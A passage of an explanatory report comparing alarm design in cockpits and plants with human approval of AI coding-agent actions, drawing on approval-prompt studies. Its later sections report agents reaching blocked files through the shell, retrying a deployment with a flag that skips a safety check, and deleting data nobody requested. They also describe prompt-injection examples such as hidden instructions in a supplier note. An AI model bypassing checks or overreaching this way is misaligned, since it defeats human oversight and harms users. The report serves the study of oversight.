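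This version of the rule took effect in January 2011, replacing one from 1977. The FAA explained that the 1977 version prescribed separate colored lights, which later technology had made outdated. In its *CRD to NPA 2009-12* (2011), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) describes its own rule, CS 25.1322, as fully harmonized with the American one.

### What a crew sees during one take-off

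Inhibiting an alert means using logic to prevent it from appearing. The FAA guide recommends this when the alert would give the crew no useful information, when one higher-level alert can replace several others, or when the alert could itself cause a hazard by distracting the pilots or prompting them to respond.

Take-off is the clearest example of the last case. Before each flight, the crew calculates a decision speed, called V1, above which they must normally continue the take-off. Up to V1 they can still stop on the remaining runway, but stopping gets riskier as the aircraft speeds up. An alert about a minor fault at high speed could startle a pilot into braking when it would be safer to fly.

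On the Airbus A320, the alerts change as follows:

1. **The pilots apply take-off power.** A warning sounds if the flaps, the surfaces that give the wings extra lift at low speed, are in the wrong position. The aircraft has hardly moved, so the pilots can easily stop.
2. **The aircraft accelerates to 80 knots.** Most alerts about faults still appear, because stopping is still fairly safe.
3. **The aircraft passes 80 knots.** The system holds back alerts that are not essential to the take-off. An engine fire warning still appears. A message on the display reminds the pilots that some alerts are inhibited.
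4. **The aircraft passes V1 and lifts off.** The same alerts stay hidden while the pilots concentrate on climbing.
5. **The aircraft reaches 1,500 feet, or two minutes pass after lift-off.** The system now shows any hidden alert whose cause is still present.

Boeing's 777, by contrast, silences even the engine fire bell from V1 (the takeoff decision speed) until the aircraft reaches 400 feet or 25 seconds have passed, because the crew should climb first even if an engine is on fire.

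These delays are acceptable because engineers have worked out in advance that the crew can safely deal with the fault a minute or two later. In its guide, the FAA asks manufacturers to document how they prioritize alerts and to provide analyses and tests showing that delayed or inhibited alerts do not reduce safety.

### One failure, one message

When an aircraft engine shuts down, it stops driving its electrical generator and hydraulic pump and stops supplying compressed air. That single shutdown could trigger four or more alerts within seconds. The FAA guide describes an "umbrella message" that replaces them with one report that the engine has shut down.

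A "collector message" combines related alerts that don't share a cause. If three doors are open, the display may show only "DOORS". Losing two hydraulic systems requires a different procedure from losing one, so a crew that saw two separate messages might follow the wrong checklist. The guide therefore recommends replacing those messages with one that leads to the correct procedure.

Both methods reduce the number of alerts without hiding that something is wrong. But engineers must know in advance which failures cause which symptoms, so an umbrella message cannot cover a chain of failures that nobody anticipated.

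### Alarm floods at Three Mile Island and Milford Haven

In March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor lost cooling water and part of its core melted. According to the President's Commission that investigated, more than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The firm that designed the control room had recognized the danger of too many alarms while designing it, but nobody resolved the problem.

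The operators were also used to alarms that required no action. A shift supervisor told the President's Commission that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit. With so many lights on in normal operation, a new one made little visible difference.

A refinery at Milford Haven in Wales had an even faster flood of alarms on July 24, 1994. After an electrical storm disturbed the plant, flammable liquid overfilled a vessel meant to keep it out of the flare, where the plant burned off waste gas. A pipe broke, and the escaping liquid and vapor exploded. The investigation by the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) found that the two operators had to deal with 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, an average of one every 2.4 seconds.

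HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* concludes that too many alarms made operators respond less effectively. It also attributes the accident to control screens that gave no overview of the process, poor maintenance, a modification that nobody had properly assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. Reducing the number of alarms might therefore not have been enough to prevent the explosion.

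### How plants reduce their alarms

Two documents now guide most of this work. EEMUA 191 is a guide first published in 1999 by the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association, an industry body based in Britain. ISA-18.2 is a 2009 standard from the International Society of Automation. Both start from the principle that an alarm must require the operator to respond. Information that requires no response belongs on a screen or in a log.

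Engineers apply this principle through alarm rationalization, a review of every alarm in the plant. For each one, a team that usually includes operators asks:

- What could cause this condition?
- What should the operator do about it?
- What happens if the operator does nothing?
- How long does the operator have?

The team removes the alarm if it requires no action or duplicates another. Otherwise, it sets the alarm's priority from the severity of the consequences and the time available, then records the answers in a database. A high tank level that will cause a spill in five minutes therefore ranks above one that will do so in two hours. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Milford Haven incident summary* also recommends documenting the operator's response to each alarm and limiting the total to what one person can monitor.

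Some alarms are useful only part of the time. **State-based suppression** automatically hides an alarm when the plant's condition makes it meaningless, such as a low-flow alarm when an operator has switched the pump off. **Shelving** lets an operator hide an alarm temporarily, for example while a technician replaces a faulty sensor. The shelved alarm stays on a visible list and returns after a set time, so the next shift doesn't unknowingly work without it.

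ISA-18.2 also sets targets for what one operator should receive:

| Measure | Target |
|---|---|
| Alarms per day | About 150, and at most about 300 |
| Average alarms per 10 minutes | About 1, and at most about 2 |
| Ten-minute periods with more than 10 alarms | Less than 1% |
| Alarms that have stayed on for more than 24 hours | Fewer than 5 on any day |
| Share of alarms at each priority | About 80% low, 15% medium and 5% high |

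The first two rows describe the same rate, since one alarm every 10 minutes is 144 a day. If the two operators at Milford Haven had divided their alarms equally, each would still have had about 125 in 10 minutes. The 52 lights at Three Mile Island were more than ten times the limit for long-standing alarms. The San Francisco intensive care units described earlier had 187 audible alarms per bed per day, so a nursing position covering two beds would receive 374 a day, which is above the maximum for someone whose main job is to watch a control panel.

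EEMUA 191 has similar targets and adds one for emergencies. It treats up to 10 alarms in the first 10 minutes after a major disturbance as manageable and more than 100 as excessive.

### The work behind a short list

An operator can trust a short list of alarms only if someone has done the analysis behind it. Cockpit designers begin with a list of failures that could endanger the aircraft, and the FAA guide asks them to link each alert to a prepared response, usually a checklist. Pilots practice these responses in training. A few alerts, such as the one for autopilot disconnection, need no checklist because every pilot should already know what to do.

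The authority then reviews the result. According to the FAA guide, manufacturers should test alerts separately and in combination, in realistic conditions and with pilots of varied experience. They should also test what happens when the alerting system fails. The guide is not mandatory, but manufacturers that use another method must still show that they comply with the rule.

Process plants have the same kind of list and prepared responses, but less outside control. ISA-18.2 and EEMUA 191 are not laws, although a regulator may treat them as good practice. Plants also differ, so engineers must repeat much of the analysis at each site and whenever the equipment changes.

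### When suppression silences a needed warning

A crew hears nothing both when an alert is inhibited and when conditions are safe, so they can't tell the two apart. This contributed to the 2008 crash of a Spanair MD-82 that took off from Madrid without its flaps and slats extended from the rear and front edges of the wings to increase lift. According to Lacagnina's (2012) account of the investigation, the pilots had skipped critical checklist items and forgotten to extend them. The aircraft stalled just after lift-off, and 154 of the 172 people aboard died.

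The MD-82 had a warning for this mistake. *Report A-032/2008* by CIAIAC, Spain's accident investigators, describes a tone followed by a voice naming the problem, such as "SLAT". The warning could sound only when the aircraft was on the ground with both throttles forward. The system suppressed it in flight because pilots normally retract the flaps and slats after take-off.

The warning system relied on an electrical relay, R2-5, to determine whether the aircraft was in the air. The same relay controlled a heater that kept ice off a temperature probe and was supposed to run only in flight. In the three days before the crash, the flight recorder showed the probe getting abnormally hot on the ground six times. After the sixth, the crew returned to parking. Mechanics cut power to the heater and released the aircraft under rules that allow flights with certain equipment out of use.

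A relay stuck in its flight position would explain both the hot probe and the silent warning. The investigators examined the relay three times but, according to the Aviation Safety Network, could not reliably establish why the warning had failed. They listed the warning's failure and the crew's poor coordination as contributing factors.

The cause was clearer in an incident the year before, when an MD-83 took off from Lanzarote with its flaps and slats retracted. CIAIAC's *Report IN 022 2007* explains that an open circuit breaker had left the aircraft in "flight mode" since maintenance the previous night, so the warning system behaved as if the aircraft were already flying. The crew had trouble finding the breaker because years of handling had turned its white marker gray.

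Both crews made the original mistake, which the warning existed to catch. A rule that hides alerts in flight depends on a signal that the aircraft is flying, so one wrong signal can disable the warning without any visible sign. Checking the warning before take-off is the simplest defense. After the Madrid crash, EASA required a check before every flight, and the FAA reminded airlines in *Importance of Standard Operating Procedures* to use procedures that ensure the warning works.

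Some pilots also deliberately switch off terrain warnings, which often become a nuisance on flights at low altitude. AVweb's *FAA Issues Notice Warning Pilots Not To Silence TAWS Alerts* reports the FAA's concern that this can lead pilots to fly into the ground, especially when the weather worsens. The warnings can still be off when a pilot flies from a clear valley into a cloudier one.

### Several alerts from one bad sensor

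The Boeing 737 MAX had the opposite problem, because one false measurement set off several alerts at once. A Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing all 346 people aboard. On both flights, a sensor on the left side gave readings that were far too high for the angle at which the wing met the air. In response, a program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

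Meanwhile, the same measurement made the captain's control column shake, which normally means the aircraft is about to stall. It also made the captain's speed and altitude readings differ from the first officer's, and each difference triggered its own alert. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how the crews had to sort through these signs while pulling against the controls.

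Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognize an unwanted nose-down movement and immediately follow the procedure for it, which includes turning off two switches. It had tested this in a simulator by moving the tail surface as MCAS would. But Boeing did not simulate a faulty sensor, so the pilots never experienced the shaking column or the speed and altitude alerts that came with the fault.

The pilots actually responded differently. The Lion Air aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight, and that crew eventually used the two switches and landed safely after working through three checklists. The next day's crew countered more than 20 automatic nose-down movements but lost control. The Ethiopian crew apparently used the switches, but the nose was already so far down that they had to keep pulling hard. The flight data suggest that they later turned the switches back on.

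The NTSB concluded in *NTSB Safety Recommendations Report Arising from the Boeing 737 MAX-8 Fatal Accidents* that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts could affect pilots' responses. It also criticized the FAA, whose guidance allowed assumptions about those responses without clear direction on how to account for simultaneous alerts. The certification rule already required alerts to be intelligible when several appeared together, so this was a failure of testing as well as of alert design.

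The Seattle Times reported in 2019 that the FAA, at Boeing's request, had excused the MAX from some of that rule's newer requirements because it was an update of an older aircraft. The MAX had no central system to rank alerts by importance. An alert that the two angle sensors disagreed would have pointed more directly to the cause, but Boeing acknowledged that a software mistake had disabled that alert on aircraft without an optional display.

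### What changed after the MAX crashes

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. One was to have Boeing consider all possible alerts when assessing, before the MAX returned to service, how pilots would respond to an MCAS failure, Aerospace America reported. The NTSB also recommended better methods of testing assumptions about pilots, and tools to help crews identify the most important failure.

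Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to act only once each time it detects a dangerous angle. Boeing also made the sensor-disagreement alert work on every MAX. These changes address the false measurement itself, so they protect pilots more directly than asking them to interpret the alerts better.

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. From the end of 2022, the act barred the FAA from certifying new airliner designs unless their alerting systems distinguished warnings, cautions and advisories and helped crews decide what to do first. Two more versions of the Boeing 737 MAX were still awaiting approval at the deadline, and Congress exempted them on the condition that they have another source of angle-of-attack data and a way to turn off false stall warnings. Congress also applied both requirements to MAX aircraft already in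 service.

### Do people miss fewer dangers?

There is much less evidence that these methods reduce missed dangers than that they reduce the number of alerts. The FAA guide draws mainly on the experience of regulators and manufacturers. Aviation's good safety record is consistent with effective alert design, but better engines, training and air traffic control have also improved safety.

The plant targets measure how many alarms operators receive rather than how well they respond. A refinery could meet them by fixing a faulty sensor that sounds all day or by deleting an alarm that someone would later need. The alarm reductions at Boston Medical Center have the same weakness.

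A more direct test would give operators the same set of faults in a simulator before and after an alarm review, then compare how many they handled correctly and how quickly. The set would need to include faults whose alarms the review had removed or suppressed, since testing only the remaining alarms would make almost any reduction look safe. It would also need to include failures that set off several alarms together, which Boeing's simulator tests left out.

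## Do people who approve agent actions miss the dangerous ones?

In the largest direct test so far, which Anthropic reported in August 2026, paid testers approved a clearly dangerous command 86% of the time. They did worse after answering many prompts, but they already missed about 83% of the dangerous commands early in a session, so fatigue that builds up during a session explains only a small part of the failure.

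### The test with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired the testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They answered the agent's approval prompts in a test environment, with none of their own code at risk. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one prompt with a dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed. Testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior.

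Anthropic compared their answers with those of auto mode's classifier, the model that reviews actions in place of the user. The table shows the overlap, calculated from the published totals.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers' catch rate was 13.6%, compared with 89% for the classifier. The testers refused only 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, so requiring both to approve each command would have raised the catch rate only to 89.6%.

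### How much of the failure was fatigue?

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. That is a drop of about 70%, compared with a little over a third in the three-week app experiment. The classifier's catch rate stayed flat, which suggests that the later commands were not simply harder to recognize.

But most of the misses would have happened without the decline. If all 1,053 testers had performed as well as they did early in a session, they would have refused about 179 commands, only 36 more than they did. The decline therefore accounts for about 4% of the 910 misses. Among testers who had already answered at least 50 prompts, it accounts for about 13% of misses.

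These estimates could be wrong in either direction. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If people who click quickly also get through more prompts, the group with 50 or more prompts would have included more careless testers from the start, and the decline would overstate the effect of repetition. But the "early" group may include people who had already answered several prompts. In the experiment with Batman pictures, response times levelled off after about four notifications, so the decline could leave out habituation that happened before Anthropic's first measurement. Showing some testers the dangerous command as their first prompt would distinguish between these possibilities.

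### Objections to the study

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result because it sells the product that includes the classifier, and it published the study when announcing that auto mode would become the default. It also tested clearly dangerous commands, which may be easier for a classifier than the ambiguous cases in real work. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found a much higher miss rate than the 17% Anthropic had earlier reported for real use, partly because auto mode did not check file edits. This is a reason to doubt that the classifier would catch 89% of dangerous actions elsewhere, but it is not evidence that people would catch more than they did in Anthropic's study.

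The choice of testers matters more for the human result. In a forum thread started by eicker, one reader suspected that Anthropic had picked people who don't check output carefully. That is only a guess, but Anthropic gives little information to rule it out. It calls the participants professional testers in its article and paid developers in a chart, and it doesn't report how much experience they had with coding agents.

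The testers also had nothing to lose. Some may have noticed the command and approved it because they assumed the test environment was safe, as many participants did in early laboratory studies of browser warnings. People would probably refuse more often on their own computers. But even if real stakes doubled the early catch rate, people would still miss two of every three dangerous commands.

Anthropic also does not report how often the testers refused harmless commands. In ordinary use, people refuse about 3% of prompts. If the testers refused harmless commands at that rate, their early catch rate of 17% shows a weak but real ability to recognize danger, while their later rate of 5% is close to what they would get by refusing prompts at random. The classifier's catch rate is also hard to interpret without its false alarm rate in the same test, since a program that blocked every command would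 catch 100% of the dangerous ones.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that asking people to confirm every few steps does not keep them safe, but questions how reassuring the classifier's results are. He points out that the classifier would still have allowed 11% of the dangerous commands, and wants more independent evidence that it can stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. For example, a software package's documentation might tell the agent to run a second package before testing, which might steal data. A human reviewer could easily approve that command, because it looks like a normal part of setup.

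### When the prompts are in plain language

People did much better in a smaller experiment reported in Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The day's tasks required 11 of the assistant's 18 actions. The other seven went beyond those tasks, which Yan calls overreach. The prompts described each action in plain language, including any recipient or amount of money.

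One group of 34 people had to approve every action. They allowed 94% of the required actions but only 40% of the overreach (96 of 238 requests), so they could tell the two apart. They spent about eight seconds on each prompt. In this group, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it post publicly that the user was traveling. About a third let it permanently delete an old work timesheet, and the same share let it read private messages.

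The catch rate of about 60% is more than four times the rate in Anthropic's study. Clear descriptions probably helped, but people also saw only 18 prompts, seven of which were overreach. Each of Anthropic's testers saw only one planted danger, and people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. The two studies also measured different things. A person who approved $12 of travel insurance may have wanted it, but few developers would knowingly approve a destructive command.

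Showing people fewer prompts did not by itself help them catch overreach. In a second group of 44 people, a model automatically approved eight of the required actions, leaving 10 prompts. This group approved 46% of the overreaching actions, slightly more than the group that saw all 18 prompts.

A third group first set rules for four types of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules but still approved 67% of the overreach that the assistant asked about. Comparisons with the other groups are less reliable because Yan recruited some of this group later and their rules determined which prompts they saw.

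### Why people miss danger from the start

One likely reason Anthropic's testers missed so much early on is that they didn't fully understand what they were approving. A command can be hard to judge even for someone who reads all of it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. Similarly, approving `cargo build`, a standard command for compiling a program, could let a malicious component read the user's login keys with no sign of this in the prompt.

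*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence from an experiment on reviewing agents' code. The researchers gave 36 people six short programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a planted mistake but passed the automatic checks. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 hidden mistakes, or 39%. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

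In 65 of the 71 failures, people did something beyond the required check, such as running the code on another example. But a check aimed at the task's requirements produced evidence that could reveal the mistake in only 35 cases, and in five of those the person misread the evidence. In 79% of the failures, people rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

A person reviewing code has more time and information than someone answering an approval prompt, so the 39% figure does not apply directly to approval prompts. But the experiment shows that a person can try to check an agent's work and still miss the problem. Plainer prompts or more expertise would help with this kind of failure, but showing fewer prompts would not. However, poor understanding cannot explain why the testers' catch rate fell during a session.

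Trust could have contributed both to the early misses and to the decline. People fixed a hidden mistake in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a task the agent had visibly failed, but in only one of 11 when the agent had completed a task correctly in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is only weak evidence that a single success can restore trust. Anthropic's testers may also have trusted the research vendor to give them a safe environment, whatever they thought of the agent.

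People may also miss dangerous actions because the stakes seem low or because they don't expect danger. One participant told Dissanayake and colleagues that the tasks "felt low stakes" and did not seem to deserve as much effort. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants which of their solutions had failed. The share of hidden mistakes that participants fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. Practice may explain some of this improvement, but several participants said they checked more carefully once they knew that the agent's work could contain hidden mistakes. Anthropic's testers encountered only one dangerous command and had no such feedback.

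The remaining explanation is that people were habituated before the study began. Someone who has dismissed thousands of dialogs may pay little attention to the first approval prompt of a session. This fits the "Miicr0s0ft" experiment, in which most people missed the suspicious name the first time they saw it. If this explanation is right, testers who had never used a coding agent should catch more dangerous actions at the start than regular users. Anthropic has not published that comparison.

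Of these explanations, poor understanding has the best support, because catch rates rose with programming skill and were much higher when prompts used plain language. But neither study separated it from the other causes in an approval prompt. Researchers could do this by questioning people right after they approve a planted command. Someone who remembers the command but cannot say what it would do did not understand it. Someone who can explain the command when shown it again, but does not remember seeing it, probably wasn't paying attention. Someone who noticed the danger and approved the command anyway may have thought nothing was at stake.

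### What developers say they do

Developers report both careful reading and routine approval. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default (answers could overlap). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after finding that the requests were all similar.

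Others blamed time pressure or the number of requests. One said a three-hour deadline would leave no time to read anything. Trust also mattered, since 32% of the survey respondents watched an agent less closely after it had proved reliable. These reasons can reinforce one another, because a developer in a hurry approves more requests unread and, if nothing goes wrong, has more reason to trust the agent the next day.

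In the same survey, 77% of developers said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% said the same about unexpected requests. Focusing on these requests makes sense when time is limited, provided developers reliably notice them. But Anthropic's testers mostly approved a command that should have drawn this scrutiny, which suggests that people either overestimate how selectively they read or behave differently on their own projects.

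A larger survey suggests that developers who carefully review an agent's code are no more careful than others when approving its actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review. Overall, 64% often did so for at least one type. The share was lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files (21%) and highest for using the internet or connected services (36%). Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

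Developers who knew of problems with agents tended to review actions less carefully. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers whose software could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported less careful approval for six of the seven action types. These are associations in a volunteer sample, and people who approve loosely may run into more problems. But they don't support the idea that warning developers about the risks would be enough to make them read prompts.

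### What happens in ordinary use

Many users avoid approval prompts. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without asking. It also reports that 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% had rules that were nearly as broad, such as permission to run any Python program. A quarter of interactive sessions began with approval prompts switched off.

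People turn off prompts deliberately, so habituation cannot be the direct cause, though annoyance with earlier prompts may well be. The 97% approval rate covers only prompts that people received, so it excludes sessions with prompts turned off.

Users often object at other points, as the 39% rejection rate for plans suggests and records of real sessions show. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in about 4% to 5% of turns. They pushed back after about 46% of their prompts, for example by correcting the agent or reporting a failure. They pushed back about as often when the agent wrote nearly all the code.

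These users were active, but they were reacting to what the agent had done or said, often after it had finished the work. A developer who notices a misplaced button may still have approved the agent's commands without reading them. The users were also early adopters working on public projects, who may be more engaged than most. The sessions therefore show that people will correct an agent when they can see a problem, but not how well they judge an action before it runs.

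Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. It took sessions that its safety system had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data, and used a model to grade how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

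The comparison depends heavily on which sessions the safety system flagged in each mode. Suppose that 10,000 manual sessions and 10,000 automatic ones each included 10 serious accidents. If the system flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 automatic ones, including all the accidents, the accident rates among flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally safe. Comparing accident rates among all sessions would avoid this problem, but Anthropic does not report them.

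Users also choose manual approval for riskier work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of auto mode when working on live infrastructure and checks each action by hand. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Manual sessions could therefore include more serious accidents even if the reviewers were doing a good job. Auto mode may have its own disadvantage, because its longer sessions give an agent more chances to make a mistake. The flagged sessions show that manual approval does not prevent serious harm, but they are weak evidence that it is less safe than auto mode.

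Public accounts of accidents show how approval fails, but not how often. Zhong and colleagues analyzed 290 reports, published between February 2024 and March 2026, of agents that damaged or leaked files or had flaws that could let them do so. Most came from GitHub, a site where developers share code and report problems. The researchers judged that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reported problems. In 80 of those 105, the user had allowed actions to run automatically. In 31, the approval prompt did not give enough information for a good decision. Six involved both problems.

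In most of these 105 cases, the user had already turned off approval prompts, so nobody had the chance to miss a dangerous one. The researchers attribute this partly to the burden of answering hundreds of prompts in a session, but a report of lost files rarely proves why someone changed a setting months earlier. Public reports also leave out cases where a developer refused a harmful command, because there was no damage to report.

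## Where does the comparison with security warnings break down?

Browser users heeded between 77% and 93% of malware and phishing warnings, but Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. The testers had nothing at stake, which may explain some of the gap, and differences between warnings and approval prompts may explain more of it. Some of these differences make approval prompts more likely to fail than warnings, while others should make them more likely to succeed.

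### More prompts, and a higher price for refusing

The best-supported difference is frequency. Chrome users seldom saw malware warnings, whereas a coding agent can show dozens of prompts during one task. People caught fewer dangers as requests accumulated, both in the three-week app experiment and in Anthropic's test, so their frequency makes approval prompts more likely to fail than browser warnings. However, Wang and colleagues overstate the resemblance when they compare approval prompts to certificate warnings that users click through more than 90% of the time. Some laboratory studies found rates that high, but the rates in ordinary use were lower.

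Refusing an agent's request is also more disruptive than heeding a security warning. A person who turns back from a suspicious page can often find the same information elsewhere. An agent's request is part of a job the user asked for, so refusing it can leave that job unfinished. This should make people more likely to approve, much as a deadline made the energy company's employees more likely to share restricted files. The evidence is indirect, because the experiments on agents did not vary the consequences of refusing.

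Even a refusal may not prevent the harm, because an agent may look for another way to finish its task. A browser does not look for another route to a page after the user turns back. Zhong and colleagues describe agents that could not open a file with their built-in tool and read it with an ordinary shell command instead. In 77 of their 290 reports, the shell offered a way around restrictions on the agent's other tools. In an example from Anthropic, an agent's deployment command failed a safety check, and the agent tried again with an option that skips the check. Automatic rules had blocked the agents in these cases, and agents may behave differently after a person answers "No". Still, a reviewer may have to recognize the same danger in several different commands.

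### A harmful sequence of permitted steps

A browser warning concerns one page, which the browser has already flagged. An approval prompt shows one step of a longer job, and the whole job may be unsafe even if every step is acceptable. *SafetyDrift* (2026) defines this problem as a sequence in which each action passes a check of its immediate context but the whole sequence breaks a safety rule. For example, reading an internal document and sending an email are each safe, but if the document contains passwords, sending an email after reading it may leak them.

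*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller example. A user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals.

1. The agent reads a note from a supplier that contains an attacker's hidden instructions.
2. Following them, it copies the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`.
3. It asks for permission to send `report.csv` to the auditor.

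An agent might ask to send a file with an ordinary name, using a tool and a recipient the user has already approved. The request might be forbidden only because of where the file's contents came from. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, which a reviewer can recognize only by connecting the request to earlier events. A local violation, such as a payment to a forbidden recipient, is visible in the request itself.

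They tested whether a better prompt would help. Eighty unpaid volunteers each reviewed 12 requests, half of them harmful, from workflows of up to 12 steps. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces:

- **Conventional prompt:** a short description of the action.
- **Exact details:** the description plus specifics such as the file and recipient.
- **Full log:** the details, the user's original instructions and every earlier event in order of time.
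- **Consequence ledger:** the same facts as the log, with a statement connecting them to the request. In the invoice case, it explains that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows, but leaves the user to decide whether that breaks the instructions.

| Interface | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
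| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| Consequence ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Connecting those facts lowered the rate of harmful approvals by about another eight percentage points, but with only 20 people per interface, the 95% credible interval ran from a 20-point reduction to a four-point increase. The ledger did not help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where people approved seven of 30 requests with either the log or the ledger.

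Catching harmful requests would be harder in ordinary work than in this test, where half of the requests were harmful and participants had no time to get used to the prompts. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare. Careful reading also takes time. At 100 prompts a day, the median decision times would add up to 55 minutes with the ledger, compared with 27 minutes with the conventional prompt.

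The automated monitor that supplies the ledger's facts gives more direct evidence that the history matters. It records which files the agent read before writing a new one, and the new file inherits the history of all of them. In symbols, if the agent reads files *z*₁ to *z*ₖ and then writes *z*′, the monitor's record *L* satisfies:

*L*(*z*′) ⊇ *L*(*z*₁) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*z*ₖ)

This is deliberately cautious, since the agent may not have copied anything from some of those files. The full monitor detected 69 of 80 cumulative violations, but only 16 without its record of earlier steps. The researchers scripted these cases, so the results do not measure how common such violations are in real work, but they do show that a reviewer who sees one step at a time will miss most of them. This makes approval more likely to fail than a warning about a single page.

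Developers also lack good examples for training automated reviewers to catch this kind of danger. *StepSafe* (2026) points out that existing datasets label a whole run as safe or unsafe, without identifying the step at which a reviewer should have intervened or the earlier evidence that would have justified intervening.

### Prompts that hide or misstate an action

Google writes Chrome's warnings, and a malicious site cannot change their wording. But the description in an approval prompt often comes from the agent, which may already have read an attacker's instructions. Hossain and colleagues cite research in which people rarely noticed that an attacker was using a compromised agent to deceive them. They also cite evidence that an agent may run something different from the action the user approved.

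Descriptions can be wrong even when nobody is attacking. Agents often use tools from other companies, and Yan notes that no central authority checks whether a tool's name and description fully state what it does. Yan had a language model label 120 of these tools by their consequences, such as sending, deleting or spending. A rule that relied on those labels to forbid one type of action would have missed 14% of the tools of that type. Prompts based on the labels would have left out the same consequences.

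An approval prompt can also show a command accurately without making its effect clear. Zhong and colleagues describe a request to Codex to replace one word in a file. The approval prompt showed a script that checked whether the file existed, prepared an error message, edited the file and searched the result. Users can therefore mistake a harmless change for a dangerous one, or the reverse.

Most users didn't understand Chrome's redesigned certificate warning, but they could still stay safe by following its advice to turn back. An approval prompt usually doesn't recommend a decision, so a person who can't judge the command has no advice to follow. This makes approval prompts more likely than browser warnings to fail when people don't understand them, although no experiment has compared the two directly.

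### What the user knows

When a browser reports a faulty certificate, a visitor usually cannot tell a careless site owner from an attacker. The main advantage an agent's user has is knowing what they asked for, so they can often recognize an action that does not fit the request. Anthropic describes a user who told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode blocked the deletion because the job might have belonged to someone else. If a prompt had shown the job's name, the user could probably have quickly told whether it was theirs.

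Wang and colleagues base much of their case for human involvement on this kind of private knowledge. A request such as "fix this bug" leaves out facts about the user's project and tolerance for risk, and even a perfect model cannot recover information that nobody gave it. They cite an experiment in which letting agents ask for clarification improved task success by up to 74%, though that result is about finishing tasks, not avoiding danger. Yan's experiment supports the point more directly, because people who had to allow or refuse every action allowed a far larger share of the required actions than of those that overreached.

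Knowing the goal helps people less when a harmful step resembles the work they requested. In the invoice example, sending a report to the auditor was what the user had asked for. People also approve actions they didn't request because they find them useful, as most of Yan's participants did when the assistant proposed calling the airport.

Expertise is a smaller and less certain advantage of approval requests over security warnings. Skilled programmers found more of the planted mistakes in an agent's code, but Linux users, who are probably more technical, clicked through more of Firefox's phishing warnings than Windows users did. Skill seems to help people who examine the work, but it may not make them more likely to examine it.

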